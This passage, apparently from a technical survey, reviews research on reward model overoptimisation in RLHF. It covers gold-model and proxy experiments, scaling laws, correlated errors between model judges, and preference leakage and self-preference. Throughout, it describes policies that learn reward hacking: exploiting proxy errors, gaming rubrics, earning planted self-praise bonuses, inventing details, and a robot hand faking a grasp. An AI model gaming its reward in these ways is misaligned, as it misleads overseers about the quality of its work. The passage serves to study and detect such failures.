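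Retraining the proxy on fresh labels should also help. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new proxy, the final gold score is higher by β d log k under the formula for reinforcement learning, provided that α and β stay the same. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds in AlpacaFarm, a benchmark with simulated feedback. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round, as the reward models came closer to the benchmark's true preferences.

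### How much the number of labels matters

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Going through 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, whereas using 8,000 different comparisons did. Beyond that, more data gave higher gold scores, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β changed with dataset size.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model. Every possible answer has an independent true reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers suits any given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the labels carry information about at most 2pM suitable ones on average. The best of m normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log m) on average, which limits what any training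 method can gain from the labels. A limit of K on the KL divergence imposes a similar ceiling, σ√(2K). Together they give

$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Once K exceeds the logarithm in this formula, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the ceiling and may lead the policy to exploit the proxy's errors. The useful distance therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels.

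Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached. With the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M. A line in log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, although tests on the two larger proxies favoured √(log M). Either way, returns diminish steeply. Squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 500 to 250,000, raises √(log M) by only 41%. The trend persisted when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, but they have yet to test it with human preferences.

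### Errors that the gold model can't reveal

In the simulation, a falling gold score is a real loss. It comes from the proxy, a smaller network trained on limited data. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to noise in the proxy's scores, and the eventual decline mainly to answers unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

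The design leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want, which the team name as their main limitation. In their riddle example, the gold model scored the pothole at 0.55 and the sponge at 0.48, so the pothole counts as the better answer in the experiment. A reader who thinks the sponge is better has found an error in the gold model that gold scores cannot reveal. Human labels can fail in the same way. The team mention an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

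They also warn that their results may not transfer to real training, partly because reward models are substantially correlated with one another. The gold model, the proxies and the policies in their experiments all used the GPT-3 architecture. Making the proxy smaller than the gold model leaves many of their shared assumptions in place, as refining the mesh does in medical imaging.

The proxy also learns the gold model's mistakes, because its training labels contain them. If the proxy's additional errors are independent, the covariance between the two models' errors in the previous section's correlated-error formula is at least as large as the variance of the gold model's error. If the gold model overrates confident wording, so will a good proxy, and a policy that learns to sound more confident will improve on both scores. Its quality as judged by people could peak earlier than the gold curve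 suggests, or not rise at all. The gold curves are therefore good evidence that overoptimisation happens and that better proxies reduce it, but a developer who trains on human labels can't use the position of the gold curve's peak to decide when to stop.

The decline also appears when one model labels the training data and a different model scores the policy. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, trained several models with DPO on a dataset whose answers GPT-4 had scored. After each pass through the data, they had Llama 3 70B compare the policy's answers with the starting model's. The win rate rose during the first few passes and then dropped considerably. Stopping where the loss on held-out labels was lowest did not solve the problem, because that policy did not have the highest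 win rate.

### Adding a second evaluator

If one model both labels the data and scores the result, a second evaluator can show whether the policy has merely adapted to that model. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024), a study of which answer pairs to label, used this check. Its gold model was PairRM, an existing reward model. PairRM labelled pairs of answers from a Llama 3 policy, which then trained on the labels with DPO. PairRM also scored the trained policy against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. The team then repeated the evaluation with GPT-4 as the judge and would count a policy as "hacked" if its results improved under PairRM but worsened under GPT-4.

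Both evaluators supported the main result, that labelling the pairs the policy was least sure about works better than labelling random ones. They differed on how best to divide a fixed number of prompts among three rounds of training. The team tried increasing, constant and decreasing numbers of prompts per round.

| Prompts per round | Win rate under PairRM | Win rate under GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
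| Increasing | 19.06% | 12.05% |
| Constant | 19.57% | 13.11% |
| Decreasing | 19.41% | 13.49% |

PairRM ranked the constant plan first, while GPT-4 ranked the decreasing plan first. Yang and colleagues recommend the decreasing plan, but the benchmark has only 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about one percentage point. The gap between the top two plans is smaller than that under either evaluator, so the different rankings are no sign of gaming. Nor is the difference in win rates between the evaluators, about 19% against 13%, since one evaluator may be stricter.

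A change during training is more informative. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models with rubrics, lists of criteria for a good answer to each prompt. GPT-4o mini checked every answer against its rubric, and the share of criteria met, weighted by importance, was the training reward. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the policy's answers to medical questions from a separate benchmark. Claude cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini, too much to grade every training answer. For the largest model, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score on the same answers climbed to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 percentage points.

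A constant bias in a judge shifts its whole curve up or down, so it can't make one curve fall while the other rises. The team therefore disregard the size of the gap and treat only the divergence as a sign of gaming. They add that the test can't rule out that the second judge's errors change as the policy changes. If that judge wrongly penalised bulleted lists, for example, its score would fall as lists became more common, even if the answers were getting better. So the team also examined the answers, which had become more alike and followed templates. This supports the view that the policy was gaming the rubric.

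A second evaluator may also make the opposite mistake and reward the same habit that the policy has learned. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted such habits. Their training reward was an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer showed a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The judge's score without the bonus served as the reference. The difference between the two scores fully reveals the planted error, but it can't reveal any bias the judge already had, because that bias is in both scores.

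In six of eight settings, the policy learned to earn the bonus while the reference score stalled or fell. The team then tested the trained models on other benchmarks. The next table shows results for policies trained on instruction-following tasks.

| Policy | Strict instruction-following test | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Trained without a bonus | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Trained with a bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |

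On the first test, the policy that praised itself scored ten points lower than the policy trained without a bonus, but it scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers in pairs. The team suggest that this model prefers answers with some of the planted habits. An evaluator whose only additional check was Arena-Hard would have missed the ten-point drop.

### How gold models and proxies are related in recent experiments

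Recent experiments differ widely in how much the gold model and the proxy have in common. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used only Qwen3 models in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained a gold model with 32 billion parameters to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used its labels to train smaller judges, some of which gave only a verdict while others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on human stories, but story-writing policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight settings.

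The gold model was a verdict-only judge, so it may have given higher ratings to policies trained by judges of its own kind. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it. They did use a second, larger Qwen3 model to compare the two groups of policies, and it chose the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, too close to an even split to settle the question. A policy could also get a high gold rating despite an obvious fault. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only side's top-rated policy began with the same line.

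Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) took more precautions in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They averaged two gold models, one built on Qwen3 and one on Llama 3.1, and trained proxies from three families on the resulting labels. Judges from a fourth family, Gemma 4, agreed with the gold models on about 86% of test pairs. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in gold score. The gold score levelled off instead of falling, which the team attribute to their KL penalty. The decline found in 2022, in runs that mostly had no such penalty, is therefore not inevitable.

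Even a good gold model scores only the prompts that the evaluator chose, so a level average score did not mean that the policies were sound. The evaluation prompts rarely contained false premises or questions without an answer, so the team also tested the policies on factual questions and on questions about things that don't exist. Policies trained against the Qwen3 proxy invented details about non-existent studies, laws and towns in at least 97% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before training. Policies trained against the Llama proxy invented far less, but often avoided answering at all. One correctly answered 2% of simple factual questions, down from 35%.

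Two further studies tested new training methods with gold models. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), the gold model and the proxy had overlapping training data, since both sets included 20,000 comparisons from AlpacaFarm. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used gold models and proxies from different families. For its larger policies, it switched to GPT-4.1 Nano as the gold model because the gold model must be more capable than the proxy.

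| Experiment | Gold model or reference judge | Proxy or training judge | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* | GPT-3, 6B | GPT-3, 3M to 3B | Architecture and gold labels |
| *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* | Llama 3, 8B | TinyLlama | Part of the training data |
| *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, smaller policies | Skywork, built on Llama 3.1, 8B | Pythia and Qwen2.5 | Gold labels |
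| Wang, Hao and colleagues | Qwen3.5, 27B | The same judge plus a bonus | Everything except the bonus |
| Yang, Guo and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o mini | The rubrics |
| Aouad and colleagues | Nemotron, built on Llama 3.3, 70B | Qwen3, 0.6B to 4B | Gold labels |
| Wang, Du and colleagues | Skywork, built on Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, 8B each | Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, 1B to 1.7B | Gold labels and, for two proxies, a family |
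| Raychev and colleagues | Qwen3, 32B | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Family and gold labels |

Choosing the gold model from another family reduces the errors that come from shared pretraining, but not those the proxy learns from the labels, which the gold model supplied in most of these experiments. To detect errors from the labels, an experimenter needs an evaluator that had no part in the labelling, such as the Gemma judges or people, and that doesn't make the same errors.

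## Evidence that related models overrate each other

A judge that did not label the training data can still make the same mistakes as the model that did. Judges can also agree because they are both right, so to measure shared error, researchers have to know how good the answers are or keep the answers the same while changing the judge.

### Reward models from the same pretraining run

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared reward models on the same answers, varying only the models' random seeds. A seed determines a network's initial parameters and which part of the training text it sees. The team pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human preferences, which produced 25 reward models per size for each task. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For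 summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

One reward model then picked the best of several summaries, and the others scored its pick. The next table gives the average scores for the largest models.

| Scorer | One random summary | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model that made the pick | 0.67 | 1.78 | 2.45 | 2.88 |
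| Models from the same pretraining run | 0.67 | 1.66 | 2.26 | 2.63 |
| Models from other pretraining runs | 0.67 | 1.51 | 2.02 | 2.35 |

Reward models from the selector's own pretraining run scored the summaries it picked higher than reward models from other runs did. Differences in summary quality can't explain this, because both groups scored the same summaries. Nor can differences in scorer quality, since each reward model shares a run with some selectors and not with others. Because the seeds were random, the shared pretraining run must be the cause.

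The correlated-error formula gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. Under its assumptions, and if all the models' scores have the same spread, the gain measured by a scorer divided by the gain measured by the selector equals the covariance of their scores divided by the variance of the selector's scores. For the best of 64 summaries, this ratio is 0.76 for models from other runs and 0.89 for models from the same run. About 24% of the variance in the selector's scores is therefore error that models from other runs don't share, and models from the same run share about half of that error. The other 76% combines true quality with any error common to all 25 models, which had the same architecture, preference labels and source of pretraining text. The experiment therefore gives only a lower limit on shared error.

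Splitting the preference labels does not remove this problem. Eisenstein and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment that trained two reward models on separate parts of a preference dataset, one to train the policy and the other to evaluate it. The two scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. But both reward models were built on base models with the same pretraining data, so the gap may understate how much the policy was exploiting errors.

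In their reinforcement learning runs, they scored the policies with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences and with PaLM 2, a Google model that had not been trained on them. PaLM 2 showed more cases in which the win rate fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. This suggests that an evaluator fitted to the same preferences can miss part of a decline. The evidence is weaker than that from the seed experiment, because the two evaluators also differed in size, pretraining and scoring method.

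### Judges and the students of related models

Models can also be related through their training data. Developers often train a small model (the student) on answers written by a large model (the teacher), then use a large model to judge the student. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour such students. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the team trained a separate student on each set of answers. They then compared the students in pairs on 1,305 questions from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, using both students' teachers as judges.

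Both judges compare the same answers, so any difference in their verdicts comes from the judges. For each student, the team's leakage score is the percentage by which its win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two judges. If each student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other judge, the score is 20%.

Li and colleagues distinguish three ways the judge can be related to the model that wrote the training answers: they may be the same model, one may descend from the other through training, or both may belong to the same family. The next table gives the scores for students built on Mistral 7B, with GPT and Gemini models as judges.

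| Relation of the writer to the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer is a student of the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer is a student of the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

The bias was almost as strong in a second generation of students. It was much smaller when the writer and the judge only came from the same family. However, the judges in the last row were also older and weaker, and noisier verdicts would lower the score even if the bias were the same.

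These students learned to imitate a teacher's answers. The effect was smaller for preference-trained policies. When the large models only labelled pairs of existing answers, and the students trained on those labels with DPO, the score was 5.2%. By a rough calculation, the standard error from the limited number of questions is up to two points, so the DPO result is probably not due to chance, but the 2.8% in the table could be.

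A high leakage score shows that each judge favors its own student, but not which judge is wrong. To find errors, the team compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones on answers from models related to it, such as Vicuna. GPT-4's error rate was 17.8 percentage points higher when people preferred the other model's answer than when they preferred the related model's. Part of this gap may come from a general weakness, such as a preference for long answers, because the comparison didn't include an unrelated judge. To show that relatedness causes the errors, an experimenter would need to compare related and unrelated judges with human verdicts on the same answers.

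Students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had leakage scores close to zero (−0.1% with Mistral 7B and 1.7% with Qwen2.5 14B). These scores don't show that the two judges were impartial, because if both rewarded the same superficial features, they would give the same wrong verdicts and the score would still be zero.

### Preference for a model's own work

The model most closely related to a judge is the judge itself. Li and colleagues looked for signs of self-preference in two public rankings: AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 is the judge, and LMArena, where people vote. The GPT-4 judge ranked one place higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena, and three related Vicuna models ranked 1.33 places higher on average. This is weak evidence, because the differences are small, only four models are involved, and the two rankings use different questions. A clearer test would have a model compare its own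 work with human work that people had graded as better. If the model still preferred its own, quality couldn't explain the choice, provided the graders were right. Having the model judge other models' work as well would help show whether it prefers its own writing or machine-written work in general.

A judge can favour related writing without being able to identify it. When Li and colleagues showed each judge two answers and asked which came from its own student, the judges were right 30% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. But a small classifier could tell the three students' answers apart with 82% accuracy, so the answers did show signs of their teachers' influence.

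Style seems to account for much of the bias. When the team asked another model to rewrite the answers in a neutral style without changing their meaning, the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%. The rewriting model may have altered some of the content too, so the drop to 9.0% may not be due to style alone.

### Errors that unrelated models have in common

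Researchers can use questions with an answer key to find errors shared by models with no known relation. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face, compared with the 33% and 13% expected if they picked wrong options at random.

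Random picking is a low standard, because many questions have one wrong option that is much more tempting than the rest. Some answer keys also contain mistakes, which would make two perfect models appear to give the same wrong answers. Differences between pairs of models are therefore more informative than the averages. On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture, after controlling for accuracy and other characteristics.

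Agreement also rose with accuracy. On Helm, it was 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 2.2 points higher when both came from the same company. Faulty answer keys may explain some of this, since they account for a larger share of an accurate model's supposed errors. Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and one from Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no public link between the two, so models from different developers can't be assumed to be independent.

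A smaller experiment more closely resembles reward modelling because its models gave graded judgements, as reward models do. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the team compared these ratings with their own. The estimated correlation between two models' deviations from the human ratings was 0.65 for models of average accuracy from different companies. This probably overstates how much error the models share, because any mistake in a human rating shifts every model's deviation in the same direction.

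Shared errors distort evaluation when one model's answers are used to grade another's. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks other models' answers correct whenever they match its own. The next table shows the effect on two models, assuming that each gives the same answer as the judge on about 60% of the questions that it and the judge both get wrong.

| Number of questions | Weaker model | Stronger model |
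|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | 77 |
| Only the judge right | 25 | 3 |
| Only the model right | 5 | 13 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9 | 4 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6 | 3 |
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 64% | 81% |

The weaker model gains more from mistakes it shares with the judge than it loses on questions that only it got right. The stronger model loses more than it gains, so a true gap of 30 points shrinks to 17. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on Helm when they used the most accurate model from each company as the judge. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. The answer key gives each model's true accuracy, so these differences are judging errors. The understatement matters most for a policy that has become better than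 its judge, because the judge will mark many of its improvements as mistakes.

Judges usually read an answer instead of comparing it with their own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) studied this case with 8,707 questions that make sense with or without answer options. Thirty-nine models answered the questions both as multiple choice and in free text. Nine judges decided whether each free-text answer was correct, without seeing the key. The study used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

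The measure of similarity has to allow for accuracy, because two models that are usually right will usually agree. The team's measure, called CAPA, is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here c_obs is the chance that the two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options and averaged over questions. c_exp is the agreement expected from independent models that give the right option the same average probability as the real ones and divide the rest evenly among the wrong options. If two models give the right option an average probability of 0.7 on questions with four options, c_exp is 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 0.52. If c_obs is 0.76, κ_p is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A κ_p of zero means that the models agree only as often as independent models would.

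Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models tend to be more similar to capable judges. After controlling for the models' accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet Llama 3.1 70B had answered 51% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and Qwen2.5 7B only 41%.

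This separates error from quality less cleanly than an answer key for the judged answers would, because the control for accuracy comes from the multiple-choice version and some models may do relatively better in free text. Goel and colleagues add that their results don't establish that similarity causes the higher scores. Testing this would require making a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable, and they consider how to do that an open problem.

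They also tested whether similarity rises with capability by sorting 130 models into five groups by accuracy and comparing each model only with models from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. These models are older than the leading judges of 2026, so the result doesn't establish how similar current models are. But it gives evaluators a reason to measure similarity instead of assuming that models from different developers make independent mistakes.

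### Training with one judge and evaluating with another

The common remedy is to use one model as the judge in training and a different one in evaluation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *MedAD-R1*, explicitly to avoid circular evaluation. They trained a small Qwen model to answer questions about medical images and explain its reasoning. During reinforcement learning, MedGemma-4B scored the explanations on five criteria, such as whether the image supported them. Three models from the GLM, InternVL and Qwen families did the final evaluation.

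In the main test, these three judges read each explanation without seeing the image or the policy's answer, and inferred which option it supported. The majority's choice matched the policy's answer 97.3% of the time, up from 94.4% before reinforcement learning. Giving the judges a new task is a better check than only changing the model, because the policy can't score well just by repeating what MedGemma rewarded. However, one judge belongs to the same family as the policy, and an evaluator should be independent of the policy's base model as well as of the training judge. The judges agreed with one another on 89.9% of a separate sample, but they would also agree if they made the same errors.

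Sometimes the judge and the model that labelled the training data are separate in name only. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, rewarded a search agent for using the documents it retrieved in its reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled 27,000 examples, and the team trained a smaller reward model on most of them. Their initial evaluation of existing agents used a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they describe as a safeguard against circularity. But they also defend keeping the older model's labels by saying that the two Claude models give highly consistent verdicts. That consistency limits how much one model can reveal about the other's mistakes.

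Zhou and colleagues evaluated the trained agent with the same reward model they had used to train it. The agent's average score for its use of documents rose from 0.608 to 0.697 over seven benchmarks. One author had labelled 100 examples by hand, and the reward model agreed with 91% of the labels. But those examples came from an agent trained without this reward, so they don't show whether the new agent had learned to exploit the reward model's errors. The share of correct final answers also rose, from 43.1% to 44.7%. This gain is smaller, but it is better evidence that the training helped because it depends on an answer key.

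*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to correct reward models that favour superficial features, uses less closely related models. It trains Qwen and Llama policies against a Mistral reward model and uses Claude Sonnet 5 as what it calls an independent evaluator. This rules out the closest kinds of relatedness, but models from different developers can still make the same errors.

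The same paper contains evidence that reward models from different families can have the same bias. The team tested five reward models on pairs of chatbot answers chosen so that style conflicted with the human vote. Before any correction, the four built on Qwen, Mistral and Llama agreed with the human vote on only 20% to 36% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The fifth, from the InternLM family, agreed on 51%. If a policy learned from the Mistral reward model to win by style, the Qwen and Llama reward models would probably overrate it too.

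How much it helps to use a judge from a different model family therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. When the evaluator compares a policy trained on GPT-4o's labels with one trained on Gemini's, the main danger is that a judge favours the policy trained on its own labels. A judge unrelated to either model should reduce this bias. To estimate how much a policy has improved, or how far it is from the best possible policy, the evaluator also needs a judge that doesn't share the errors common to most models. A judge from a new family may meet this requirement, but the evaluator can't confirm that without evidence that doesn't come from model judges, such as an answer key or human labels.

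### Why adding judges doesn't remove a common bias

Evaluators often average several judges, which reduces the noise in a score. The overstatement of a policy's gain, however, depends on the covariance between the judges' errors and the training reward's. For k judges with errors e₂₁ to e₂ₖ, that covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}\Big(e_1,\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_{2j}\Big) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{Cov}(e_1, e_{2j}).$$

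The panel's covariance is the average of its members' covariances. In the earlier Gaussian example, the judge's errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the training reward's errors, and its estimate of the gain was 1.87 when the true gain was 1.25. Ten such judges would still give an estimate of 1.87 on average, with a smaller error bar. A panel reduces the bias only if it includes judges that share less error with the training reward than the judge it replaces. Afrin and Shihab's 2026 result implies that we can't determine whether it does from the judges' scores alone.

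Several reward models can also be averaged to form the training reward, which helps somewhat because it reduces the errors that a policy can exploit. Eisenstein and colleagues used the average of five reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries. The larger T5 evaluator preferred these picks to the starting policy's summaries in 90.0% of cases when the five models came from different pretraining runs, and in 87.3% when they came from the same run. The figure for a single reward model was 85.3%.

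The estimates from the seed experiment are consistent with this order. If error specific to one model or one run makes up 24% of the variance of a single model's scores, averaging five models from different runs cuts this part of the variance to about a fifth of its size. Averaging five models from the same run does not reduce the half of it that they share. Neither average reduces errors common to all the runs.

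During reinforcement learning, the policies learned to exploit those shared errors. In the dialogue data, about 8% of answers were lists, and preferred answers were no more likely to be lists than rejected ones. After training against an average of five reward models from different runs, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Policies trained to summarise Reddit posts wrote summaries twice as long as before, and policies trained for factual accuracy left out numbers. Training against each reward model separately produced the same kinds of change, so the errors did not show up as disagreement among the models. The team found these changes by reading the policies' answers and comparing them with the human preference data.

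## Testing a reference before relying on it

An evaluator can use four tests to judge whether a reference is sound. They are more informative than agreement among model judges, which can't show soundness because the judges may share the reference's errors. Checking how well the reference fits the labels already collected takes almost no extra work. Simulating labels from several response models and training on each set takes computing time. Testing the reference on questions with known answers requires a collection of such questions. Checking it on the outputs of a trained policy takes the most resources, because every new policy needs new verdicts.

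### Fit to the labels

Under the Bradley-Terry model, majorities can't form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. An evaluator can look for cycles wherever people compared three or more answers to one prompt. Some will appear by chance. If three answers are equally good and each pair gets one vote, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so about a quarter of such triples will contain one. To get a baseline, the evaluator can simulate labels for the same pairs from the fitted reference several hundred times and count the cycles in each simulation. The reference fails this test if the real labels contain more cycles than nearly all of the simulated ones.

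Counting majority cycles misses some failures. In the earlier example with three answers, A beat B and C, and B beat C, so there was no majority cycle, yet no set of scores could reproduce the win rates. Summing the log-odds around each loop, as Xing did with Chatbot Arena votes, would detect this failure, but it requires many votes per pair. A dataset with only two answers to each prompt contains no loops within a prompt, so it can't fail either check.

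The evaluator should also look for pairs whose win rates the reference gets wrong. In the same example, A beat B 55% of the time, but the equal-shares fit predicted 47%. A gap of that size reaches two standard errors only after about 160 votes on the pair, and most preference datasets have only one vote per pair. The usual solution is to pool pairs. Among all held-out pairs where the reference predicts a 60% chance that a particular answer will win, that answer should win about 60% of the time.

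The pooled rate can hide errors that cancel. Suppose the favoured answer wins 68% of the time when it is the longer of the two and 52% when it is the shorter. If both cases are equally common, the overall rate is exactly 60%, but the reference gives too little weight to people's preference for longer answers. Evaluators should therefore repeat the comparison within groups defined by length, topic, labeller and anything else the model might have left out.

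A reference can pass all of these checks and still rank answers wrongly, as in the earlier example where the majority gains a little from one answer and the minority gains a lot from the other. A good fit is also weak evidence of how well the reference ranks answers unlike those in the data.

### Labels from the wrong model

Using the same response model in a simulation both to generate labels and to learn from them is called an inverse crime. Experimenters can avoid it by deliberately mismatching the two models. They pick a true reward, generate labels from several response models, train every learner on every set of labels, and score the resulting policies under the true reward. The results form a table with a row for each label generator and a column for each learner.

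Knox and colleagues ran a small version of this test in their study of how people compare short stretches of behaviour. The standard assumption is that people prefer the stretch with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards collected along the way. The alternative that Knox and colleagues proposed is the regret of the stretch. Where actions have predictable results, this is

$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big[\text{rewards collected} + V(\text{end})\big],$$

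where V is the highest total reward attainable from a given position. Both models use the Bradley-Terry formula, with partial return or negative regret as the score.

Suppose a van is five moves from its destination and each move has a reward of −1. Ignoring any bonus for arriving, V(start) is −5. Two moves towards the destination return −2 and leave three to go, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two moves away also return −2 but leave seven to go, so the regret is 4. Both stretches have the same partial return, so the partial-return model predicts an even split, while the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first stretch 98% of the time.

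The two models agree when both stretches have predictable results, start in the same place and run to the end of the task. Most preference training treats a chatbot's answer as a single step, which removes the difference in practice. The difference matters for robots and for language models that act over many steps.

Knox and colleagues first trained each model on labels it had generated itself, in 100 random versions of a delivery game. The next table shows in how many games the learned reward led to near-optimal behaviour.

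| Number of labels | Regret model, own labels | Partial-return model, own labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

These figures show how well each model would work if people followed it exactly. When Knox and colleagues swapped the labels, both models did worse than on their own labels. The partial-return model did better on regret labels than the regret model did on partial-return labels, so the regret model, which had the better results on matched labels, appeared to be more sensitive to mismatch.

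A learner can also fail on its own labels. In some games, the van could take a gamble that gained 1,000 or lost 50 with equal chance. The regret model reached near-optimal behaviour in all ten of these games, while the partial-return model did so in none. Partial return compares outcomes, so noiseless labels establish only that winning beats playing safe and playing safe beats losing. That order is the same whether the prize is large or small, so the labels don't determine whether the gamble is worth taking.

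#### The same models on human labels

To test the models on people, Knox and colleagues had to know what those people wanted, so they taught online workers to play a delivery game with rewards in dollars. Players gained $50 for reaching the destination, lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and lost small amounts for each move. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 workers. Because they had set the rewards, they could score each learned policy under the true reward.

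With all the labels, both models led to near-optimal behaviour. When the researchers split the labels into small training sets, the regret model succeeded more often. The largest difference came from the first batch of 1,437 labels. On a scale where 0 is a policy that moves at random and 1 is the optimal policy, the regret model scored 0.999 and the partial-return model −12.7.

The matched results for the 100 games show no sign of a failure that severe. Its main cause was the choice of pairs. In the first batch, both stretches in a pair always contained the same number of moves before the game ended. Adding a constant to the reward for every move therefore didn't change the choices the partial-return model predicted, so the labels couldn't determine whether the reward for moving was negative or positive. If a learned reward makes it positive, the best policy under that reward keeps moving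 and never finishes the delivery.

The random games had included pairs in which one stretch ended early. When Knox and colleagues removed these pairs from the simulations, the partial-return model did worse even on labels it had generated. A matched simulation could therefore have revealed the problem before anyone paid for labels, if it used the kind of pairs people would see.

The fit test is also evidence against partial return here. The next table gives the average loss on held-out human choices, where lower means better predictions.

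| Model of the choice | Loss |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Free weights on start value, rewards and end value | 0.548 |

The last model contains the other two as special cases, so its lower loss shows that neither is quite right. Relative to the rewards collected, people weighted the value of the starting position about half as heavily as the regret model does. The regret model still recovered a nearly perfect policy, so an imperfect fit doesn't always lead to a poor policy.

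#### Changing the labellers instead of the model

An experimenter can also influence people to choose more as the preference model predicts. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught labellers to calculate either partial return or regret and to choose accordingly. Some then labelled the same delivery game, and others labelled a new game with different rewards. Another group got no such training but was asked either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to suggest partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to suggest regret. The next table compares each group with a control group.

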